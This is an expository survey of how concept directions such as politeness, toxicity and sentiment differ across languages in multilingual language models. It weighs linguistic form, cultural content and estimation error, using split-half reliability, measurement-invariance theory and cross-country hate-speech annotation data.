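# Culture or Language? What the Language-Specific Parts of Concept Directions in Multilingual Models Encode

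## Concept directions and why they differ between languages

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. A multilingual model does this for many languages with a single set of parameters. For every token, each layer of the network computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Abstract properties of text are often represented fairly simply in this space. Politeness, toxicity, truthfulness or sentiment may each correspond to a single direction, so that the further an activation lies along it, the more of the property the text has. A vector that points this way is called a concept direction.

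Researchers have studied concept directions mostly in English. When they repeat the procedure in Japanese or Swahili, they get a vector that is similar but not identical to the English one. For politeness, the Japanese and English vectors could differ because speakers of the two languages count different things as polite, and the model learned this from their writing. They could also differ because Japanese grammar marks politeness in verb endings and English grammar does not.

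### Computing a direction

The usual recipe needs only a stack of contrasting texts. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, applied it to seven concepts, among them fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness, in 16 languages. One of their pairs for harmfulness sets a request for a tutorial on making breakfast against a request for a tutorial on making a bomb. They ran each text through the model and recorded the activation at its last token. If $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$ are the activations of the two texts in pair $i$, the direction for concept $c$ in language $l$ is the average difference over all $N$ pairs:

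$$v_c^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^+ - r_i^-\right)$$

The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the vector also runs from the centre of the negative texts to the centre of the positive ones. Braun (2026) defines it this way in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

Subtracting one mean from the other removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common on average. If the polite and impolite examples are both in Japanese, the Japanese script adds about the same amount to both means and cancels out, at least to the extent that the model represents script and politeness separately. Anything that differs between the two sets remains, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

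A concept has a separate direction in each layer. Xu and colleagues found that directions from different languages are most similar in the middle layers and less similar near the input and output, so the measured similarity between two languages' directions depends on the layer.

A new text's projection score is the dot product of its activation with the concept vector. Xu and colleagues tested their vectors by measuring how often the positive member of an unseen pair outscored the negative one. Guessing would give 50%. Even their smallest models passed 65% in every language known to be in the training data, and BLOOMZ-7B1, which has about seven billion parameters, passed 81% in ten of twelve languages.

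A pairwise test like this needs no threshold, but a content filter does, because it scores one comment at a time and must classify each as offensive or not. With a threshold, script and other constant features matter again. They cancel when one computes the direction but not in the score of a single text, so Japanese texts as a group may score higher or lower than English ones for reasons unrelated to politeness. Braun measures scores from the midpoint between the two means and scales them so that the negative mean is at −1 and the positive mean at +1. Doing this separately for each language would remove the offset.

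Two more terms come up constantly. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to predict a label. A logistic regression probe also yields a direction, but it picks the one that best separates the labelled texts, where the difference of means looks only at the two centres. In Braun's experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat, probes separated positive from negative activations almost completely even for behaviours where the difference of means left a lot of overlap. (With 1,000 training points in a space of 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can nearly always find some separating direction, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

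Steering means adding the vector to the activations while the model generates text, $h' = h + s\,v$, where $s$ sets the strength. If adding a politeness vector makes the output more polite, the direction plays some causal part in producing politeness. However, Braun found that steering pushed the answer the wrong way for roughly a third of test questions.

### The shared part and the rest

Given one direction per language, the simplest way to separate what the languages have in common from what they don't is to average and subtract:

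$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} v_c^l, \qquad d_c^l = v_c^l - \bar v_c$$

Here $L$ is the set of languages, $\bar v_c$ is the shared component, and $d_c^l$ is the language-specific component of language $l$. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used the same calculation in *ReCoVeR the Target Language* to help keep a model from drifting into the wrong language. They averaged the model's activations over translations of the same sentences, one average per language, and took the mean of those averages as the content the translations share. They then subtracted that mean from each language's average to get a vector for the language, which they added to the model's activations. These vectors have an obvious interpretation because the sentences were translations of one another and little but the language varied, whereas the language-specific component of a politeness direction has no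 such obvious interpretation.

As an invented example, suppose the space had only two dimensions, and the politeness direction were (4, 1) in English and (4, −1) in Japanese. The average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for English and (0, −1) for Japanese. So the two languages share a large part of the politeness direction, along the horizontal axis, while the vertical coordinate rises with politeness in English and falls with it in Japanese.

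Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here the dot product is 16 − 1 = 15 and each vector has length √17, so the cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88. That is high in a space of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine near 0.

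But directions with a high cosine can still differ enough to change how a text is classified. For example, a text whose activation is (2, 1) scores 9 on the English direction and 7 on the Japanese direction. With a threshold of 8, the text is polite by the English direction and impolite by the Japanese one.

Something similar happens in real models. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports high cosines between single-language and multilingual sentiment vectors, but the two kinds of vector often lead to different choices of layers and neurons to steer. They led to the same layers in 14 of 20 cases for Gemma-3, 16 of 20 for Qwen-3 and 8 of 20 for Llama-3.2. In middle layers that both vectors selected, the neurons they had in common never made up more than 34% of all the neurons selected by either. Part of this difference is probably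 an artefact of selection, because a cut-off can include one neuron and exclude another that scores almost the same. Still, a method that relies on such a cut-off will behave differently with two vectors that look nearly the same.

The split also depends on which languages are included. With two languages the remainders are always equal and opposite, so they can't show whether English or Japanese is the unusual one. If we add Korean, which also marks politeness on the verb, and assume its direction is (4, −1) as well, the average moves to (4, −1/3). The English component then grows from (0, 1) to (0, 4/3), though the English direction hasn't changed, and the Japanese one shrinks to (0, −2/3). A language-specific component is therefore always relative to the set of languages compared, and in most studies that set leans towards languages with plenty of text.

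Applying the averaged direction to every language has its own drawback, but the first question is what the language-specific remainder consists of.

### What the remainder may contain

There are three candidates: linguistic form, cultural content and estimation error. Any real remainder is likely to be a mixture.

Linguistic form is how a language expresses something, including its script, tokens, grammar and choice of words. In Japanese, *taberu* and *tabemasu* both mean "eat", but speakers use *tabemasu* to show respect to the listener. English speakers show respect with phrases like "could you" or "would you mind". Japanese verbs also tend to come at the end of the sentence, so a method that records the activation at the last token records it at or right next to the respectful ending. In English, the last token could be almost anything. This alone could make the Japanese direction differ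 from the English one, even if speakers of both languages agreed on how polite every sentence was.

Cultural content is a difference between communities in what counts as an example of the concept, how strongly it counts, or what the concept includes. For example, English raters might find it polite to turn down an invitation with "Thank you, but I can't come on Friday," while Japanese raters reading a faithful translation might find it rude because it lacks an apology. Changing the verb endings in the translation would not remove this disagreement. In this case, if researchers built each direction from texts labelled by local raters, the polite Japanese texts would contain more apologies than the polite English ones, and the Japanese direction would point partly towards apologising.

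As a rough rule, a difference between languages is one of form if the judgment stays the same under translation, and one of content if the judgment changes even though the translation is good. Some cases are hard to classify. The Japanese *sumimasen* can be an apology, a thank-you or a way of calling a waiter, and when it appears in a refusal, it is hard to say how much is contrition and how much is convention. Hershcovich and colleagues, whose 2022 survey much of this literature builds on, make a finer division between linguistic form, common ground, what people talk about, and values. The last three all count as content here.

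Content can get into a direction through the labels, as with the imagined raters, or through the model itself. If Japanese text on the web pairs refusals with apologies, the model may represent the two close together in Japanese regardless of who wrote the labels. Xu and colleagues machine-translated English datasets into 15 languages and kept the English labels, so any differences they found between languages can't come from raters who disagreed. In a footnote, they acknowledge that concepts can vary by culture and leave the matter to later work. Their example is duty-based ethics, where some cultures stress individual responsibility and others social obligation.

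Even when two languages share the same true direction, estimation error makes their computed directions differ. Two people who collect different sets of polite and impolite English sentences will compute two different English vectors. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves how this error shrinks in a simple case where the concept examples stay fixed and $N$ comparison examples vary at random. The total variance of the difference-of-means vector is the total variance of a single comparison example divided by $N$, so using ten times as many comparison examples cuts the variance to a tenth.

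To test how many pairs are enough, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, then recomputed it from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times per size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

Comparing two languages involves two estimated directions, each with its own error. If both have a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them is about 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. Directions estimated from two samples of 150 pairs in the same language could therefore differ nearly as much as the invented English and Japanese vectors, whose cosine was 0.88. The actual cosine between two such estimates may be even lower, because Braun's reference vector included the pairs being tested. Any claim about a language-specific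 component needs a baseline for this error, such as the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of one language's data.

More data reduces only random error. A difference of means also picks up any systematic imbalance between the two sets of texts, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical imbalances. If the polite Japanese examples come from business letters and the polite English ones from customer reviews, the two directions will differ partly because letters differ from reviews, however many examples there are.

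The wording of the prompt also affects the direction. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they contained an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Within one model and one language, the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest values tended to come from pairs where only one prompt included the answer, which makes sense because the model is computing different things at those two points. On average, the vectors steered about equally well. A cosine of 0.3 between a Japanese and an English direction would therefore mean very little unless both came from the same type of prompt.

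Differences between languages can also come from the model's training, rather than from sampling error or differences between speakers. In BLOOMZ-7B1, Xu and colleagues found that the four languages with the least training text had the lowest similarity to the rest: Tamil (0.50% of the data), Telugu (0.19%), Swahili (0.015%) and Chichewa (0.00007%). With so little Chichewa text to learn from, the model may represent fairness poorly in that language.

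The outlying languages still showed a pattern by family. Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian, had very similar directions, as did Swahili and Chichewa, both Niger-Congo. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports the same kind of pattern for vectors that represent the languages themselves, which form clear groups by family but share a component across families.

The family groups may reflect linguistic form, since related languages share grammar. Some evidence supports this. After Xu and colleagues controlled for the amount of training text in each language, the similarity of concept directions in LLaMA2-chat-7B correlated at 0.77 with genetic relatedness and 0.63 with syntactic similarity, but only 0.21 with geographic closeness. However, speakers of related languages often live near each other and share customs (Tamil and Telugu are the main languages of adjoining Indian states), and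 using translated data had already excluded one way culture could affect the directions. Separating the two explanations requires a crossed design, which varies language and culture independently.

### Why a language is not a culture

Japanese is a convenient example partly because most of its speakers live in one country, which is unusual among big languages. People use English daily in the United States, Nigeria and India, and Arabic from Morocco to Iraq. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources.

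Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, call languages and cultures "at best approximately equivalent". They add that Arabic, English and Chinese are standardised varieties that people write in many contexts, which a model probably merges to some degree.

A language's direction is an average over its communities, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose texts by people in Madrid gave the direction (4, 2) and texts by people in Buenos Aires gave (4, −2). Pooled equally, they would give a Spanish direction of (4, 0), which is the shared component in the earlier English and Japanese example. Spanish would then appear to have no cultural content of its own, even though the directions for the two cities differ more than the English and Japanese directions in that example. An unequal mix of texts would make some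 cultural content appear.

Researchers use language as a stand-in for culture despite its known limits, and they have good reasons. The main one, given by Bui and colleagues, is that a question always has a language, whereas the asker's country, health system or beliefs appear only if somebody states them. Hämmerl and colleagues considered separation by language the best available way to tell cultural contexts apart inside a multilingual model. Language and culture are also linked. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) describes language as both a product of culture and a process through which people create it, so we would expect a community's text to carry some trace of its norms.

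Medical practice sometimes differs along language boundaries. Bui and colleagues note that American osteoporosis guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty variables in addition to bone density, gender and age. A model that answered differently in German and English would reflect a real difference in practice, though the American answer might not suit an English speaker in Dublin.

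Researchers also use proxies for culture partly because they are convenient. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and found that the datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. They suggest this may trade depth for scale. They also warn that language, region, nationality and demographic group are not equivalent, and that using any of them as a proxy can make a culture look more uniform than it is. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) is somewhat less critical of proxies and treats prompt language, value surveys and assigned personas as partial evidence about a culture.

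When a study compares a Spanish concept vector with an English one and its texts name no country, each vector reflects a mix of communities that speak the language, usually in unknown proportions.

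## How cultural content could be told apart from linguistic form

Even if researchers had enough data to remove all estimation error from their Japanese and English politeness vectors, and could cancel every effect of grammar and script, cultural differences between the speakers might not appear in the vectors. This is because two communities can disagree about politeness while the directions for their languages match exactly.

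### Four forms of cultural difference

The easiest kind of difference to notice is a direction that points a different way in one language, like the Japanese one that leaned towards apologising in the example of the declined invitation. This lowers the cosine between the two vectors.

Two communities may also share the direction but place the same act at different points along it. Suppose the politeness direction is (4, 0) in both Korean and English. Korean speakers often need to know who is older to choose the right verb endings, so asking a new colleague's age may seem ordinary to them, while English speakers may find it rude. If the model represents the question at (1, 0) in Korean text and (−1, 0) in English text, its projection scores are 4 and −4. Comparing the directions would hardly reveal this difference, because each is an average over many examples and one disputed act barely moves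 it.

Communities can agree on the direction and on every score but set the threshold differently. For example, raters in two countries might give a hundred comments the same scores on a scale from harmless to vile. If one group calls comments offensive starting at a score of 3 and the other at 5, they disagree about every comment that scores from 3 up to 5.

Finally, one language may divide the concept differently or lack it. In Japanese, *tabemasu* ("eat") shows respect to the listener and *meshiagaru* (also "eat") shows respect to the person eating, and a speaker can use either without the other. If Japanese speakers also judge the two kinds of respect separately, the model may need two directions where English needs one. A single Japanese vector would then be a blend that depends on how many examples of each kind the researcher collected. A missing concept is harder to spot, because subtracting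 one mean from another nearly always gives a nonzero vector. The usual method would therefore produce a direction even for a concept the speakers don't have, and that direction would reflect whatever else differed between the two sets of texts.

A language-specific component doesn't prove a cultural difference, since grammar, scarce training text and estimation error also produce one. Identical directions don't rule out a cultural difference either, because disagreements about single acts or thresholds can leave them unchanged. Linguistic form can also imitate these disagreements, which a cosine doesn't detect. If Japanese script adds 2 to the score of every Japanese text, Japanese raters who apply the same standard as English raters will seem to call things offensive from a score of 5 instead of 3, which makes them look more tolerant than they are.

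### Why one culture per language cannot settle the question

In an invented example, statements about calling older relatives by their first names are scored by their projection onto a "disrespect" direction. English texts from the United States average 0, and Hindi texts from India average 6. The gap of 6 is the sum of a language effect and a culture effect, but the two averages aren't enough to work out the size of either. The gap could come entirely from linguistic form or entirely from culture, or Hindi script and grammar could add 9 while Indian norms subtract 3.

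For example, texts might score 0 on average in American English, 2 in Indian English and 6 in Hindi. The American and Indian English texts differ in culture but share a language, so culture accounts for 2 points of the difference between American English and Hindi. The Indian English and Hindi texts differ only in language, which accounts for the other 4. This split assumes that the two effects add, meaning that switching from English to Hindi raises the score by 4 in any country.

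Hindi texts from the United States can test the assumption. If the effects add, these texts should average 0 + 4 = 4, and a score of 4 would confirm the split. Suppose they average 7 instead:

| | United States | India | Effect of moving to India |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Hindi | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Effect of switching to Hindi | +7 | +4 | |

Hindi now adds 7 to the score in American texts and 4 in Indian texts, while Indian culture raises the score by 2 in English and lowers it by 1 in Hindi. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size here is 4 − 7 = −3. Averaging the effects gives 5.5 for language and 0.5 for culture, but neither average is the effect in any actual group of texts. A researcher who had collected American Hindi instead of Indian English would also have had three cells, but would have concluded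 that language contributes 7 and culture −1.

Culture and language are harder to separate in real data. Indians who write online in English probably have more schooling, on average, than those who write in Hindi, so the two Indian cells differ in more than language. People who write Hindi in the United States are mostly migrants or their children, who may have kept Indian norms. Indian English also has its own wording, so part of the 2 attributed to culture in the example could come from linguistic form. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people from many countries to label the same texts in one language, or by changing the country named in a prompt while keeping the prompt's language fixed.

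Translating the same items into a second language is not enough to separate culture from language. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short dilemmas about values, such as obedience against personal freedom, and gave them to eleven models in both English and Russian. The ranking of the models largely held when the language, topic, role or sampling temperature changed, but absolute scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. A shift between the two languages can't come from different questions, because the items were the same. But a Russian prompt may bring in Russian norms along with Russian grammar, so the shift could come from culture or language, as could the gap between 0 and 6.

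### Measurement invariance

Cross-cultural psychologists had this problem with questionnaires long before it arose with language models. If Japanese respondents average 3.1 on a scale and Americans 3.8, the two groups may differ in the trait, in how they use the scale, or in what they take the questions to mean. *Empirical validation study and psychometric evaluation*, which tests a scale of populist attitudes in Portugal, gives the same three explanations for a gap between groups when nobody has shown that the scale works the same way in both.

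The standard model treats the answer to item $i$ as

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the person's level of the underlying trait, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept $\tau_i$ as the answer expected from someone at the mean of the trait. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses William Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance: $F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$. This means that two people with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group $g$ they belong to.

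Researchers test for invariance in steps. They check whether the same items measure the same number of factors in each group (configural invariance), then whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance), then whether the intercepts are also equal (scalar invariance). According to *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, equal loadings are enough to compare difference scores and correlations across cultures, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

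The model carries over to activations if we treat each coordinate of the activation as a questionnaire item. For coordinate $j$ in language $l$:

$$h_j = \tau_j^l + \lambda_j^l\,\xi + \varepsilon_j$$

Now $\xi$ is how polite the text is. The intercept cancels in the difference of means, as the constant effect of script did, so if the noise averages out the direction is

$$v_j^l = \lambda_j^l\left(\bar\xi^{+} - \bar\xi^{-}\right)$$

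The concept direction is the vector of loadings multiplied by the difference in politeness between the two sets of texts. Comparing directions between languages therefore tests only the loadings. The intercepts cause the offset in single-text scores by adding $v \cdot \tau^l$ to the score of every text in language $l$.

| Invariance | In a questionnaire | In a model's activations | Comparisons it allows |
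|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same number of factors | The concept exists in each language and needs the same number of directions | Whether the languages share the concept at all |
| Metric | Equal loadings | The same concept direction in each language | Differences between two texts' scores within a language |
| Scalar | Equal loadings and intercepts | The same direction and the same baseline score | Average scores, and one threshold for every language |

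A cultural difference violates configural invariance if one language divides a concept differently, and metric invariance if the concept's direction points elsewhere in one language. Disagreement over whether a particular act fits the concept, or over the threshold for applying it, violates neither. Researchers can infer these two kinds of disagreement from scores only after establishing scalar invariance, because otherwise the scores may differ due to a language's baseline.

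Establishing it is difficult because, in the equation, raising $\xi$ by a constant $c$ for every text in a language has the same effect as raising each intercept by $\lambda_j c$. Scores alone therefore can't show whether a language has a higher baseline or its speakers find everything slightly ruder. Researchers could address this with anchor texts on which raters from both communities agree. Any gap between the languages on those texts would then come from form, or something else about the model, and researchers could subtract it before looking at the disputed texts.

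*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, a questionnaire study from education research, compares Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on several scales. Forcing the loadings to be equal across the two groups worsened a standard index of model fit by at most 0.007, within the accepted limit of 0.01. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well worsened it by between 0.023 and 0.061. In a language model, the equivalent would be two languages that share a direction but need separate thresholds. The unequal intercepts could come from the translation or from different norms, and the study includes no comparison that would separate these causes.

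Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. According to Didenko and colleagues, Christian Welzel and others consider strict invariance an excessive requirement for comparing cultures, while Bart Meuleman and others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Sokolov found that even Welzel's index of emancipative values, which GYROval adapts, is not invariant across countries, except for the part about pro-choice attitudes. It would be odd to hold a model's activations to a standard that large human surveys fail to meet. But how strict to be depends largely on the use. A filter that applies one threshold to forty languages has to account for intercepts, which can be ignored when the only question is which of two Hindi comments is ruder.

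Psychologists also take unequal loadings to mean that groups do not share an understanding of the construct, as in *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*. This conclusion doesn't carry over to model activations, where Japanese verb endings at the last token can change the loadings without any difference in understanding.

Invariance tests on a model's own questionnaire answers aren't a safe substitute. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and others that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am tidy" should disagree with "I am messy". Scores on the two kinds of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, which tended to agree with both or reject both. Equal loadings across two languages in such data might show only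 that a model has the same answering habit in both.

A language's baseline may shift the scores for some concepts only slightly. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) projected French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto directions in the model Qwen3-4B. The two sets separated clearly along directions that involved French or Spanish, but overlapped substantially along a male–female direction. This is encouraging, but French and Spanish are closely related and share a script, and gender is less likely than politeness to depend on a language's grammar.

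### A variance split in a translation model

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, divided activations into additive parts and an interaction, much as in the two-by-two example, but with word meanings and languages as the factors. The model is a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which Meta trained to translate among 200 languages. "Concept" here means the meaning of a word such as *water* or *dog*, and not a direction. Mathewson took 101 meanings from the Swadesh list, a vocabulary of basic words that languages rarely borrow from each other, and recorded the activation of each word in 135 languages. Each of the 13,635 activations is then a sum:

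$$e_{c,l} = \bar e + \mu_c + \ell_l + \varepsilon_{c,l}$$

The terms are the overall mean, a shift for the meaning $c$, a shift for the language $l$, and the interaction, which is how far a word lies from the sum of the other three.

When each word entered the model alone, meaning accounted for 44.7% of the variance, language for 25.7% and their interaction for 29.6%. Mathewson also placed every word in the same English frame, "I saw a ___ near the river." Meaning's share then rose to 64.4% and language's fell to 3.8%, so the shared context removed most of each language's constant offset. The interaction's share stayed about the same, at 31.8%.

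For concept directions, the interaction is the part that matters. Subtract the activation of one word from that of another in the same language, and the language shift drops out:

$$e_{b,l} - e_{a,l} = (\mu_b - \mu_a) + (\varepsilon_{b,l} - \varepsilon_{a,l})$$

A politeness direction is also a difference between texts in one language. Its shared component corresponds to the first bracket and its language-specific component to the second, but the 29.6% is not necessarily the share of meaning that varies with culture.

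The data don't support that reading. Each cell holds one activation, for one translation of one word, so the split can't separate a stable interaction from an effect of the researcher's choice of synonym. Two or more translations per cell would make that separation possible. The design also has no factor for culture. Each language appears once, without a country, so the interaction, like the gap of 6, contains whatever varies between languages.

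The words that agree least across languages seem to differ mostly because of linguistic form. Mathewson scored each meaning by the average cosine between its activations in every pair of languages. Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for nature 0.72, while pronouns and words like *this* and *that* averaged 0.45. Mathewson attributes the low scores of pronouns to grammar, since some languages mark gender, respect or whether "we" includes the listener, and others don't. *Bark*, *lie* and *fly* scored low because each has two meanings in English, and *louse*, the lowest at 0.12, is rare in the web text used for translation data. Training also affects agreement. The 40 languages with the most resources had an average cosine distance of 0.24 from the other languages, compared with 0.30 for the remaining 95.

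Mathewson gives good evidence that the interaction has structure and is not just noise. If the Hausa word for *man* is shifted away from its expected position, the word for *woman* tends to be shifted in a similar direction. Across 15 related pairs of meanings in the English frame, the cosine between the two remainders averaged 0.17, against about zero for seven unrelated pairs. But this structure could come from grammar and vocabulary rather than culture. The highest values were for *man* with *woman* and *I* with *we*, and the words in such pairs often behave alike within a language.

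Swadesh words are about as free of cultural dispute as vocabulary gets, yet their interaction is near 30%. A remainder of similar size for politeness would therefore need no cultural explanation. The comparison is loose, because it sets single words in a translation model against sentences in a chat model, but a cultural explanation would still need its own evidence.

The same work exposes a problem with cosines. Mathewson measured how closely the difference between two words in each language lines up with the average difference across languages. The alignment was high on average, at 0.84, but it was higher for unrelated pairs such as *tree* and *red* (0.86) than for pairs within a domain (0.82). The expected value is roughly

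$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two average meanings and $\sigma$ is the size of the language-specific shifts. With $\sigma = 5$, a distance of 10 gives 0.89 and a distance of 5 gives 0.71, though the languages disagree by the same amount in both cases. A direction that contrasts bomb-making with breakfast should therefore look more universal than one that contrasts slightly polite with slightly curt requests, whatever the speakers think. Ranking concepts by their cross-language cosine mixes up how much cultures differ with how stark the examples were.

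### The noise floor

None of this applies unless the vectors are reproducible. Split-half agreement, the cosine between directions computed from two halves of one language's examples, measures how much the vectors vary from estimation error alone.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured it for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, spread over 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer in each model and the other fifteen to measure agreement, always keeping all four pairs on a topic in the same half. They then averaged the cosine over 100 random splits. For messages by native writers, read at the last token, the results across three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama were:

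| Language | Split-half agreement | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737 to 0.870 | about 1.14 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 | 1.78 to 2.03 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 | 2.57 to 2.95 |

The three languages ranked in the same order in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. This order matches how many tokens each model splits a word into, but Said and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other. With only three languages, the amount of training text or the grammar could explain the order just as well.

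The Yoruba directions were unstable even though the models represented sentiment in Yoruba. In the smallest Gemma model, agreement was 0.101, but a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of unseen messages correctly, against 50% for guessing. Probes did better than chance in every language and model. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the difference of means points in a repeatable direction.

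Split-half agreement also gives a reference for comparing two languages. If the halves of a language agree at $r$, a standard correction estimates the reliability of the full-sample vector as $g(r) = 2r/(1+r)$. Two vectors with the same true direction and unrelated errors then have an expected cosine of $\sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)}$. Said and colleagues used this formula to compare texts from different sources within a language, but it can also be applied across languages. In Gemma 4 E4B, English (split-half agreement 0.870) and Hausa (0.762) have an expected cosine of 0.90. In Gemma 4 12B, Hausa (0.598) and Yoruba (0.185) have an expected cosine of 0.48. A measured cosine of 0.5 would therefore suggest a real difference between English and Hausa in E4B, but it is about what identical directions would produce for Hausa and Yoruba in 12B. Said and colleagues caution that the formula's assumptions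 may not hold for activations and that the reference isn't a strict upper limit.

The source of the texts also affected the directions. Hausa and Yoruba directions from native writing had a median cosine of 0.338 with directions from human translations of the English messages, and 0.398 with those from machine translations. The language was the same, so the texts differed in who had composed the content and in the traces that translation leaves. The cosine fell below the reference by more than the uncertainty interval in seven of fifteen comparisons with machine translation, and in none with human translation. Directions from machine-translated data, like those of Xu and colleagues, may therefore differ from those from native text.

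High agreement shows that a direction is repeatable, but the direction may still track something other than the intended concept. In one AfroLlama setting for Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens, agreement peaked at 0.943. The sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues excluded such layers, but imbalances other than length could also produce a stable, irrelevant direction.

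### What would count as evidence of cultural content

A study that attributes a language-specific component to culture is convincing to the extent that it meets the following criteria.

- The cosine between the two languages falls clearly below what their split-half agreement predicts, with the same layer, prompt type and kind of text. Otherwise there may be no difference to explain.
- Language and culture vary separately, in at least three cells and preferably four. With one country per language, a study can establish that a difference exists but not what causes it.
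- People in the communities concerned disagree in the same way as the model's representations, on faithful translations of the same texts. If a Hindi direction leans towards deference to elders, Indian raters should also weigh age more heavily than American ones do.
- The study reports scores and thresholds as well as cosines, and uses anchor texts to estimate each language's baseline. A study that reports only cosines can't find disagreements over single acts or over where to draw the line.
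- Adding or removing the component changes answers that rightly differ between cultures, and leaves the output's language, grammar and fluency alone. If the component carried only verb endings, steering with it should change the endings and leave the judgments as they were.

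## How people's judgments of politeness, morality, emotion and offence differ

If part of a concept direction reflects culture, it should match some disagreement among people. The evidence on how people disagree comes from questionnaires and from annotation studies, in which raters label or score texts. Communities may differ in how severely they judge the same item, or in how they organise a concept, meaning which features count towards it or how its parts relate to each other. Ratings show differences in severity much more readily than differences in organisation, and the studies of offence deal almost entirely with severity.

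### The same English posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares judgments of hate speech across countries while holding the language fixed. For its dataset, CREHate, people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing collection that leans towards North America. They found the other 600 by searching Reddit and YouTube comments for words that people in the four countries other than the United States had named as hateful. Five annotators per country judged each post, and the majority decided the country's label. The annotators were nationals who lived in the country and had spent most of their lives there, and they all read the same definition and examples before starting.

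All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. On average, a pair of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts, with a range from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Like the cosine between two directions, these figures need a baseline, because any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the 25 annotators of each post, ignoring country. The random panels agreed on 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An average pair of countries therefore disagreed on 21% of posts, when two mixed panels would have disagreed on 19%. Some pairs differed much more from the baseline. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often than random panels, far outside the range of chance, while Australia and Britain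 agreed more often than random panels did. (A better baseline would be two panels from the same country, but that requires at least ten annotators per country.)

Agreement was also lower between countries that are further apart on an index of cultural distance (correlation −0.66). This is weak evidence because it is based on only the ten possible pairs of five countries.

Script and grammar can't explain the gaps, since everyone read the same text. Differences in recruitment might explain them, at least for Singapore, whose labels differed most from the rest. Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporean annotators through Tictag, the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the others through Prolific, and they acknowledge that the platforms have different users.

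Some of the disagreement is also about what a post means. One post uses a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa called the post hateful, while majorities in Singapore and the United States did not, perhaps because many of them didn't know the word. Countries agreed less often on the posts gathered for the study (76.2%) than on those from the American-leaning collection (80.5%). Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and judged why people had disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of cases to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic. They were guessing at other people's reasons, and their own initial agreement was only moderate, but their findings suggest that many annotators shared an idea of hate speech and applied it differently to particular posts. Comparing concept directions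 would miss most of these differences in how people applied the idea.

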